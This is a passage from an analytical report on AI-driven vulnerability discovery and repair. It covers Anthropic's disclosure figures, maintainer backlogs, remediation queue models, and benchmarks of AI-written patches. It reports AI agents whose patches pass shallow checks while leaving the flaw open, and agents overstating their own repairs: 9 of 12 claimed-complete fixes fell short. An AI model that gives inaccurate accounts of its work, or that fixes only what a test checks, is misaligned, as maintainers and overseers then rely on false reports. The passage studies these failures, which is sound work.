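A waiting period can't explain the whole gap, though. For flaws reported before 2027, Anthropic's policy is to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. The 421 patches on the dashboard in late August should have been public by mid-October, but the November ledger had only 217. Around 200 fixes were either overdue or in the ledger without the right label. Anthropic has since acknowledged a related delay. Some high- and critical-severity flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are past their deadline and still not public, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days.

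629 is probably closer than 217 to the true number of upstream fixes. But outsiders can check the 217 one by one, and it is fair to ask that of a company reporting on its own product. VulnCheck's separate list, compiled from public records, has 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, so the ledger is missing much that is already public.

The choice also affects VulnCheck's most quoted comparison, that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months and only 15 fixes. The ledger gained 15 fixes in that period, but the dashboard gained 208. Fixes were still being made, though they remained very far behind the findings.

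#### Duplicates and the 94 per cent

Anthropic's ledger labels a finding "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If someone else already knew about the flaw, the entry goes under "withdrawn", along with retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after an edit. The rise in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, therefore does not support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. EconoTimes adds that the two earlier entries were labeled "merged", so the September and November figures are not directly comparable.

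Rediscovery does happen. Garrity found 18 flaws in the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived, and Anthropic says it is seeing more such cases. The duplicates, by contrast, are bugs that Anthropic sent to the same maintainer more than once. On 8 October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. On 2 November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225 direct reports. If both figures measure the same thing, about a third of the reports were duplicates or withdrawn findings that someone had to read to identify.

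The valid rate of 94.2 per cent is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged real, including bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainer will not fix. It measures how often the model was right that the code had a flaw, not how often its report was new or useful.

In the same figure, the number of findings the firms had rejected fell from 432 on 26 August (5,008 reviewed, 4,576 confirmed) to 367 by November. More reviewing cannot reduce the number of past rejections, so Anthropic must have reclassified some rejected findings or dropped them from the count. Its notes on the November update explain other revisions but not this one.

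#### Maintainers' verdicts

Maintainers apply a stricter test than the firms do, and the few results available from them are worse. Poireault reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's account, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet judged nine. They had therefore confirmed 24 per cent of the 25 they had decided. Earlier in the year, Mythos Preview had produced five findings for curl, of which Stenberg accepted one.

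These results do not refute the firms' 94 per cent rate, which comes from a different set of findings. VulnCheck traces the 34 reports to OSS Scanner, a service that sends the model's reports to maintainers before any person has checked them. Curl is also only one project. But its maintainer had to work through 19 wrong reports to find six minor flaws, which shows how much work unchecked reports can create.

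Severity ratings show a similar split. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic's own comparison with the outside firms found exact agreement in 88 per cent of 1,868 cases, but it includes only findings that made it into the ledger, and Anthropic reports the most serious ones first. In May, Anthropic counted every finding initially rated high or critical that the firms had assessed, and the firms agreed with that rating for only 62 per cent. A maintainer who sorts reports by the rating in the subject line would put many of them in the wrong order.

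### Programmes that check more, or send a fix

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published results from a pilot called Codename MDASH. The pilot began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 private reports to six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). At most about one raw finding in 20 became a report.

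商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the pilot worked. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers reproduced each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before anyone wrote to the maintainer. The pilot covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. By 15 November their maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes were in an official release.

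OpenAI's counterpart is Patch the Planet, part of a wider security programme called Daybreak (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). According to a running count kept by the security company Trail of Bits, the initiative had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases by August 2026 and confirmed 1,357. Maintainers had merged 466 fixes, and another 213 were waiting for a decision.

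| Programme | Reports | Fixed in the project's code | Share | Known to be in a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | Unclear |
| MDASH, 15 November | 99 | 55 | 55.6% | 14 (14.1%) |
| Patch the Planet, August | 2,036 | 466 | 22.9% | Not given |

MDASH's apparent lead over Anthropic's programme, which is more than fourfold, depends on what Anthropic means by "patched upstream". Anthropic's two published descriptions differ on whether a fix must be in a release or only in the code. The lead is real if 629 is a count of fixes in the code. If it is a count of released fixes, the matching figure for MDASH is 14.1 per cent and the two programmes are nearly level.

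I would expect some of it to be real either way.

The six projects took part in the pilot, came from a list of projects that GitHub already funds, and received a proposed fix with each report. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin. The number of reports per project does not explain the difference, because MDASH sent about 16 to each project and Anthropic sent an average of seven or eight.

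Checking AI findings is hard to scale. MDASH's researchers spent about two days on each project. If that is one team's time, the team would need 1,360 working days, or more than five years, to cover the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard. Patch the Planet divides the work differently by sending fixes as well as reports. Half of its confirmed bugs had a fix that maintainers had merged or were considering, though a merged fix can still be wrong.

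Google's older service of this general type, OSS-Fuzz, accepts established projects that matter to many users. Anthropic borrowed those entry criteria for OSS Scanner.

### Owners fixing their own code

The fastest fixing on record comes from organisations that search their own software. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to companies for scanning their own code, used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That same spring, volunteers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software. By November, Anthropic said that more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems had been fixed.

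Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, and the stages of a fix show why. A company that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to contact a stranger, wait for a reply or negotiate disclosure. Its engineers know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, so they spend less time arguing about severity. They have the tests and the authority to change the code, and they do it in paid hours. If findings pile up, a manager can move people from other work, as Mozilla presumably did to get through 271, but the sole maintainer of libmoth, the invented image library, has no one to reassign.

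But unlike Anthropic's open-source record, the owners' figures count fixes without counting findings. Mozilla's 271 fixes may cover nearly everything the model found or only the bugs worth fixing first. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, and the partners together found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month, but Anthropic did not publish how many they had fixed. Organisations also tend to scan when they have time to act on the results, which makes them look faster at fixing bugs than they usually are. A study would need a comparison group to show whether Glasswing partners fixed more than they would have done anyway.

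### Reports as a queue

Remediation capacity is the number of flaws a team can fix in a given period. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens when AI raises the number of findings and capacity stays where it was. If B is the backlog of unfixed flaws, a is the number of real, fixable flaws arriving each month and μ is the capacity, then

change in B per month = a − r, where r is the smaller of B and μ

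The team works at full capacity while there is a backlog and otherwise fixes whatever comes in. The backlog grows whenever a exceeds μ, and it stays under control only if the long-run average of a is below μ.

The arrival rate is a = θkλU, where U is the number of undiscovered flaws in the code, λ is the rate at which people would normally find them, k is the factor by which AI speeds this up, and θ is the share of findings worth acting on. Setting a equal to μ gives the largest speed-up a team can absorb, k = μ / (θλU).

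Suppose libmoth now has a few helpers, and together they can fix ten flaws a month. Before AI, they received six valid reports a month, so they can keep up if reports grow by a factor of at most 10/6, or about 1.7. Then several companies use their models to search libmoth for flaws, and valid reports rise fivefold to 30 a month.

| End of month | Reports received | Flaws fixed | Reports open | Wait for a new report |
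|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 2 months |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 4 months |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 6 months |
| 6 | 180 | 60 | 120 | 12 months |

After six months, 120 reports are open, and a new one waits a year if the team takes them in order, even though the team has not slowed down. A dashboard would show a third of the reports patched, with almost no new reports patched on time.

The backlog also remains after the surge ends. If arrivals fall back to six a month, it shrinks by four reports a month and takes 30 months to clear. Doubling capacity to 20 a month from the start would have left a smaller backlog of 60 reports after six months, with a three-month wait, but both would still have been growing.

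Disclosure deadlines make the wait dangerous. Under Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws, a report to libmoth would miss its deadline once ten others were ahead of it, and the queue reaches that length halfway through the first month. Anthropic agrees a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large batch, but libmoth's 30 reports come from several finders, and that agreement does not bind the others.

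Wrong reports also take up maintainers' time. Suppose libmoth's team has 40 hours a month, and each report takes an hour to read and each valid flaw three more to fix. That gives the ten fixes a month. If the team first reads all 30 new reports to find the worst flaw, it has ten hours left and fixes three. If it reads only what it has time to fix, it fixes ten but may leave the worst flaw unread for a year. Faghani represents this as a fall in the quality of triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, once more reports arrive than people can sort.

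In the model, each flaw found leaves one fewer to find, so arrivals will eventually drop by themselves if developers add few new flaws. On this hopeful view, 2026 is a one-time surge as decades of accumulated bugs are found. Faghani replies that most software keeps changing and that new code brings new flaws, which keep arrivals from falling below a certain level. It is not yet clear which view is closer to the truth for open source.

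Faghani also simulated 260 connected company systems. With AI finding flaws eight times as fast, the average backlog was 0.33 flaws per system when remediation capacity was doubled, and 0.88 when the only change was segmenting the network to limit how far a break-in can spread. The measure of overall risk was also lower with doubled capacity, at 0.66 against 0.83. These figures come from a network built around a few hubs, yet according to the paper's abstract, segmentation does more than faster fixing in such networks. The stability condition carries over to volunteers, but the numbers do not, because all the inputs are invented and the model is of a company that controls its own systems.

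The Glasswing totals roughly match what the condition predicts. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws every 30 days between 22 May and 26 August, and about 90 every 30 days from then until 2 November. Over the same two periods, going by the ledger for August, new reports rose more than fivefold, from about 220 every 30 days to about 1,230. Some of the recent reports will get patches later, and three snapshots are not many, but this is the pattern expected of a queue at full capacity.

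### How maintainers have responded

A Netty maintainer in the MDASH pilot said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for everything at once, unchecked, presumably because they would rather do their own sorting than wait for the firms. Curl uses a public tracker for less serious reports, which saves the work of handling them in secret. More projects are also opening GitHub's private reporting channel, so not every project is becoming less open to reports.

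Finders have also changed their behaviour. Anthropic now sends guidance with each report, and a patch or workaround where it can. It launched OSS Scanner in October because people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The service moves the checking from Anthropic to maintainers, so it helps only those with time to do it.

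Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a voluntary service and covers pausing or leaving it. Anthropic built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. The overwhelmed projects have the longest queues, so finding flaws faster would only add to the wait.

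## Testing whether AI-written fixes work

An AI system can shorten a maintainer's queue by writing the repair as well as the report, as Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes already do. But a wrong repair makes the queue worse, because the maintainer either loses time finding out that it is wrong, or merges it and closes the report while the flaw is still there.

A verified fix is a patch that someone other than its writer has checked and found to close every known route to the flaw and break nothing else. Testers can check only the routes they know about, so a fix can lose its verified status when someone finds another. Verification also applies to only one version of the software, and older versions that people still run may lack the fix.

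The success rate of AI-written fixes can fall by more than half when they must also leave everything else working. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report on 23 matches in which two teams of AI agents each defended a server while attacking the other's. The agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of the 46 defences. They patched a flaw and kept the server fully available in 23.9 per cent, and in 15.2 per cent they also kept every intruder out.

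### Four ways to check a patch

The simplest check is to replay the exploit that proved the flaw and see whether it still works. The second is to run the project's regression tests, which check that features still behave as before. The third is to attack the patched code in new ways, often with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. The last is to have an expert read the change.

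Suppose three AI models each send a patch to libmoth, the invented image library. An image 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high makes libmoth set aside too little memory. Patch A refuses images exactly 65,536 pixels wide. Patch B refuses any image more than 10,000 pixels wide or high. Patch C checks the size properly in the main image function but leaves the thumbnail function unchanged.

| Patch | Replay | Regression tests | Fuzzing the main function | Expert review |
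|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | Passes | Fails | Should fail |
| B | Passes | Passes, unless a test opens a large image | Passes | Should fail |
| C | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails if the reviewer looks for similar code |

All three patches pass the replay test. An attacker can get around patch A by swapping the width and the height. Patch B fixes the flaw but also rejects a hospital's microscope images, which are 40,000 pixels wide, and a fuzzer looking for crashes won't detect that. Patch C gets past the fuzzer because a fuzzer tests only the functions someone has connected it to. An expert could catch all three, but experts make mistakes, and their time is projects' scarcest resource.

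Regression tests can be too weak or too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests in a well-known benchmark for general programming, then examined 100 AI-written patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes. But for 53 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the tests were too strict. They required details specific to the reference solution and had to be corrected.

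### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest in automatic patching so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 48 scored challenges from real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most of the flaws were newly written, so that a model could not rely on a memorised fix.

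Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring of the AI Cyber Challenge in *SoK*. An input that proved a flaw earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six. A submission's value fell from full marks if it was immediate to half marks at the deadline, so a correct patch sent at the last minute (three points) still beat an instant proof (two). Carney, the programme manager, wrote in the award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, "Patching is worth more than finding." Linking a proof correctly to its patch earned up to seven more points, and a wrong link could lose a team as many.

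Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for that challenge. The published reductions, 6 per cent for a team that was right half the time and 13 per cent for one that was right 40 per cent of the time, fit the multiplier

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of correct submissions. This was lenient, since few maintainers would shrug off a contributor whose patches were wrong half the time. It still decided second place. Only 31.7 per cent of the patches from Theori, a security company, were correct, and the penalties dropped it to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

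The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, not just those from the team that submitted it. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), they also reviewed patches by hand after the contest, so stopping the crash was not enough.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They therefore patched 68 per cent of all the planted flaws, as the editor's note on the page confirms, and 80 per cent of the flaws they found. One sentence on the page wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws "identified". At the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had patched 15 of 59 planted flaws, or 25 per cent.

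The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches, all for Java projects and none for C projects. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched.

The same researchers then tried two simpler coding agents on the planted flaws and had security experts review the patches. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the experts rejected 20 of those patches, and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches limited how many times a loop could run instead of fixing the reason it never ended, and one gave images the wrong colours at their edges. The most accurate of the leading competition systems did better, with 16 to 21 per cent of their patches wrong. The more accurate teams had generally tested their patches against several exploits, fuzzed the patched code or had a model criticise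 the patch before submitting it.

### What benchmarks count as a fix

SEC-bench is a set of 300 known flaws in C and C++ projects. It counts a patch as successful if the patched program no longer crashes on the single input supplied with the flaw. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the coding agent Codex, scores 97.3 per cent on SEC-bench. They doubted that such a high score meant the flaws were actually fixed.

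One example is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler has to pack them into a list. A wrong constant made it skip this step in some cases, and another part of the program then crashed trying to read a list that wasn't there. The developers corrected the constant, while the AI agent added a check where the crash happened. The check stopped the supplied exploit, which worked on text strings, but a similar operation on arrays still triggered the flaw.

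The developers fixed 92 of the SEC-bench flaws outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64 per cent of these cases, the agent changed a listed function and still passed.

Shen and colleagues also suspected that the models remembered the real fixes. They scored each patch's similarity to the developers' patch from 0 to 1, weighting the changed lines at 60 per cent and the structure of the surrounding code at 40 per cent. They treated any patch scoring above 0.75 as memorised, and an average of 25 per cent of patches across three agents did so. High similarity does not prove memorisation, because a simple flaw may have one obvious fix.

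Their own benchmark, PatchBench, is built to make both shortcuts harder. It contains 213 flaws that need to be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of each project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They then generated new inputs, some that trigger the flaw in other ways and some that are harmless. A patch passes only if it stops all the harmful inputs, gives the same output as a hand-checked reference patch on the harmless ones, and passes the project's tests.

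| Agent and model | Stops the original exploit | Stops related exploits too | Preserves other behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit about as often on these disguised flaws as on SEC-bench, so memorization probably explains little of its high SEC-bench score. The weakness of the check, which only replays the original exploit, explains more. Replay also understates progress between models. When both run on the OpenHands agent software, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score two points apart on replay and 16 points apart on the full test.

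The agents could spend up to $5 on each flaw, and raising the limit as much as fivefold hardly helped. Sixty-seven of the flaws were not solved by any of the 11 agents tested. The flaws in the test are harder than average by design, and a sound repair would fail if it behaved slightly differently from the reference repair on a harmless input. But each agent also got a working exploit and a ready-made build environment, which is more than many bug reports include.

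AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025) tests fixes for flaws found by fuzzing. It replays the crash and also checks for side effects. BountyBench tests agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, so that a model's attack and defence scores can be compared.

### 1Password's FLAWED study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published a test of how well AI models patch flaws too new for them to have seen. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, count a patch as successful if it closes all known exploit paths and doesn't wrongly change how the program behaves. F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

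The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The projects disclosed these flaws between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted recent flaws because fixes for older ones tend to end up in training data. They also chose only flaws whose real fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

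Each model worked in three modes, writing the patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. Nine prompts for each flaw varied in tone and detail, and some gave the model wrong information about the cause or the repair. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 6,480 patches. The researchers dropped 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix.

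1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

- 26.0 per cent closed the flaw and changed nothing else.
- 20.1 per cent closed the flaw but also changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9 per cent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. In Spring AI, attackers could pass text to an unsafe component that ran it as code. Both models often escaped certain characters, marking them to be read as plain text, when the sound repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page, only 17 per cent of the patches fixed the flaw robustly.

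Fix rates depended heavily on the guidance the model received. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports a fix rate of 65.0 per cent with correct guidance, 50.4 per cent with none and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. These rates seem to include patches that closed the flaw but changed other behaviour, since 1Password gives a rate of only 31 per cent for clean fixes with correct guidance. Models often followed wrong guidance even when their own test runs contradicted it. A triage note with a mistaken guess about the cause could therefore be worse than no note.

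#### How far to trust the 26 per cent

The two models graded the patches, each marking its own and the other's. The flyingpenguin blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* is very hostile to the study, but its most useful figures come from the study's own paper. The models' grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9 per cent of the time. For the kernel flaw, called Copy Fail, 248 patches repeated a mistake from the Linux maintainers' first fix, and the graders caught 24 of those patches.

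Correcting this mistake would have little effect on the clean rate. Even if the graders had marked all 224 missed patches as clean, removing them would lower the rate by only 3.7 points, to about 22 per cent. The errors on other flaws are harder to estimate, and some may have made the clean rate too low.

The study also doesn't compare AI-written fixes with human ones. The Linux maintainers got Copy Fail wrong at first, and flyingpenguin adds that the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced an AI-assisted patch from Trail of Bits with their own, which attackers could use to crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate how often human fixes fail, but they show that AI-written fixes shouldn't be judged against a 100 per cent success rate.

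The 26 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how well AI patches work in general. The researchers picked hard flaws and included prompts with false information, and 1Password now says that critics thought the study's constraints may have held the tools back. The models tested have also been overtaken. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted that the study left out Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol have appeared since. The pattern of failure is better supported than the percentage. Models patched the path shown in the exploit and missed a parallel one, much as they did in SEC-bench and in the agents' patches for DARPA's flaws.

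### Attacking the repair again

A patch may stop every exploit its writer had and still fail against an attacker who reads the patch. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 on five software environments whose flaws had no public fix or advisory. Some contained real, still unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately.

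In one experiment, a defending agent changed the code, and an attacking agent then read the change and tried to attack again. Both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted a code change. The attacker also won if the patch did not build or broke the program, so this count may overstate how often it got past a working patch. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one of those, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then found a way around it.

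A second measurement separates the two kinds of failure better. The researchers looked at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit no longer succeeded, and tried other exploits. At least one worked at 92 of those points, or 17.6 per cent. This figure shows how often replaying only the original exploit would have made a repair look complete too early. It is not a failure rate for finished patches, because some of the repairs were half-finished and many came from the same sessions.

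The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. On the nonpublic tasks, the researchers had scores for 12 repairs that agents claimed were complete, and 9 of those fell short of full marks.

Repair remained difficult even for stronger models. GPT-6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, averaged about 0.28 out of 1 on 28 graded repairs, though it scored full marks on some. GPT-5.5 repaired 178 of 209 publicly known flaws in the same study, but those repairs only had to build and stop the known exploit. Its higher success rate reflects an easier test as well as easier or more familiar flaws.

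### What maintainers merge

Outside the laboratory, the usual evidence that a fix works is whether maintainers merge it, meaning accept it into the project's code. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to popular GitHub projects up to August 2025. Maintainers had merged 52.4 per cent and closed 32.4 per cent without merging, and the rest were still open.

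Merge rates vary widely by agent and programming language. For bug fixes, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports an overall rate of 65.0 per cent, with 81.6 per cent for Codex and 42.4 per cent for GitHub Copilot. For agents' security changes, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports 68.3 per cent for Python and 51.2 per cent for Rust. These gaps do not necessarily reflect quality, because developers who ask an agent to fix their own project are more likely to merge the result than strangers who did not ask for it.

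Maintainers merged most of the accepted bug fixes quickly, but merged a minority only after long delays. The systems in DARPA's final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, so when a fix takes weeks, most of that time is spent waiting for people.

A merge is weak evidence that a fix works. An automatic scanner found at least one new weakness in 15.4 per cent of the 675 security changes, and maintainers merged many flawed ones, although such scanners also raise false alarms. A refusal is also weak evidence that a fix fails, because maintainers often rejected changes for missing tests or inactive discussions. The same caution applies to the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard.

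In Patch the Planet, engineers review the model's patches before they reach volunteer maintainers, which should catch many bad ones. By 22 June 2026, the engineers had opened 64 public pull requests and maintainers had merged 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of these added tests or tools rather than repairing a flaw. The programme's counts also do not measure how many merged fixes would withstand a new attack.

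### How much time a patch saves

The success rate matters to a maintainer because checking a patch takes time. In the earlier example, libmoth's team fixed ten flaws a month, spending one hour reading each valid report and three on the repair. Suppose each report now comes with an AI-written patch that takes an hour to check. If it is wrong, the team writes its own. With p as the share of patches that are right, the average time per flaw is

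1 + 1 + 3 × (1 − p) hours

This is less than the old four hours only if p is above one third. If p is 26 per cent, as in FLAWED, the team would fix 9.5 flaws a month, slightly fewer than without the patches. If p is 59.2 per cent, as GPT-5.6 Sol achieved on PatchBench, the team would fix 12.4. This calculation optimistically assumes that an hour's check catches every wrong patch.

Even with perfect patches, the team would still have to read each report and check each patch, so it could complete only 20 fixes a month, fewer than the 30 valid reports it receives.

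## How fixes are released and spread through dependent software

Once maintainers merge a good patch, releasing it can take longer than the repair did. Schoen (2022), of Project Zero, measured the two periods separately for open-source web browsers, because anyone can see the day a fix enters their code.

| Browser | Flaws | Report to public patch | Public patch to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
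| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| All three | 75 | 8.8 days | 37.3 days | 46.1 days |

On average, users waited 46 days after a flaw was reported for a fix they could install, and 37 of those days came after the patch was public. A perfect AI-written patch, delivered the moment the report arrived, would have saved about nine days. The remaining 37 are also more dangerous, because attackers can read the patch while users have nothing to install. Firefox's developers deliberately delay adding security patches to the public code, which lengthens the time before a patch is public but shortens the time between its publication and release.

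### How long vendors and projects take

Between 2019 and 2021, Project Zero reported 376 flaws, and vendors had fixed 351 of them when Schoen counted. Fixes took an average of 61 days, and the average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. Linux developers averaged 25 days, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly release schedule explains much of its figure.

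All of these vendors had a deadline. When Project Zero's researchers had earlier let vendors choose the publication date, many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in a 14-day grace period. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the deadlines. Schoen also warns that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports than on other people's.

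Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table of its reports, listed 107 reports for 2026 by 3 November. Vendors had fixed 57 of them, in a median of 42 days. Another 44 were still within their deadline, and six had passed it without a fix. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats the 50 open reports as censored puts the time until half the reports are fixed at 71 days. This estimate could easily move by several days, because ten of the open reports were exactly 70 days old.

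Most maintainers never hear from Project Zero, so a broader sample is more informative about open source. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson traced 4,080 fixes for 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. In 78.8 per cent of cases, developers had written a fix by the day the flaw became public. About a quarter of the remaining flaws were still unfixed 30 days later. These figures probably make the record look better than it is, because the researchers found flaws through links to their fixes and so missed any that nobody fixed.

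Coordinated disclosure aims to fix a flaw before announcing it, but open-source projects do much of the fixing in public. More than half of the flaws studied had a fix in the public code over a week before disclosure. Project Zero considers publishing a source patch usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw.

Li and Paxson also provide a rough baseline for human error, which the tests of AI-written patches lack. They estimate that about 7 per cent of security fixes were incomplete and about 5 per cent broke something else. They extrapolated these rates from 50 cases checked by hand. They could count a failure only if a later change referred to the flaw or its first fix, so the true rates are probably higher. The typical incomplete fix went uncorrected for half a year.

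Developers do respond to severity once they know about a flaw. In the same study, they had fixed 88.1 per cent of high-severity flaws before the public announcement, but only 58.8 per cent of low-severity ones. Przymus and colleagues, who counted from the day a flaw entered the Linux kernel, did not find that severe flaws were fixed sooner. The median time to a fix was 2,115 days for critical flaws and 1,562 for low-severity ones. Most of that time probably passed before anyone knew about the flaw.

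Przymus and colleagues found that CVEs stayed open for a median of 34 days, and a fifth were still open after 150 days. The time to a fix was more closely associated with the project than with the flaw. The median was 25 days in more active projects and 64 in less active ones. Projects with more than 1,000 contributors took 68 days, compared with 24 to 28 for smaller ones. All these associations were weak, so they don't reliably predict how fast any one project will respond.

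### The upstream patch gap

Google Project Zero (2026) published the dates for one serious case of what Willis calls the upstream patch gap, the delay between a fix becoming available and product makers including it. The flaw was in Dolby's audio decoder, which most Android phones contain. Android phones decode incoming audio messages before the owner opens them, so an attacker could exploit the flaw just by sending one.

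| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Project Zero reports the flaw to Dolby | 0 |
| 18 September 2025 | The first fix reaches ChromeOS, Google's laptop system | 84 |
| 8 October 2025 | Google's Pixel phone team receives a fix from Dolby | 104 |
| 15 October 2025 | Project Zero publishes the flaw | 111 |
| 12 November 2025 | Samsung becomes the first phone maker to patch | 139 |
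| 5 January 2026 | Pixel phones get the patch | 193 |

Pixel owners waited 109 days for a fix after Dolby finished the first one, longer than Dolby had taken to write it. The flaw was public for 82 of those days. Project Zero had told Dolby that the flaw was highly exploitable, and had built a working attack in about eight person-weeks. Dolby nevertheless said in its advisory that the most common result was a crash or restart of the media player. Android rated the flaw moderate, while Samsung rated it critical. Android has since changed its rules to rate future flaws of this type as critical.

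Patch times show signs of improvement. Google Project Zero (2026) describes a Pixel 10 driver flaw that Google patched in 71 days. It was the first Android driver flaw from the researcher who reported it to be patched within 90 days. According to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, three earlier flaws in another Google driver, BigWave, took 199 to 201 days to patch.

Project Zero started publishing tables of the flaws it reports in July 2025 to shorten the time between a supplier's fix and its adoption in products that use the supplier's software. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it lists the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. Phone makers and others downstream then know that a fix may be coming and can ask for it.

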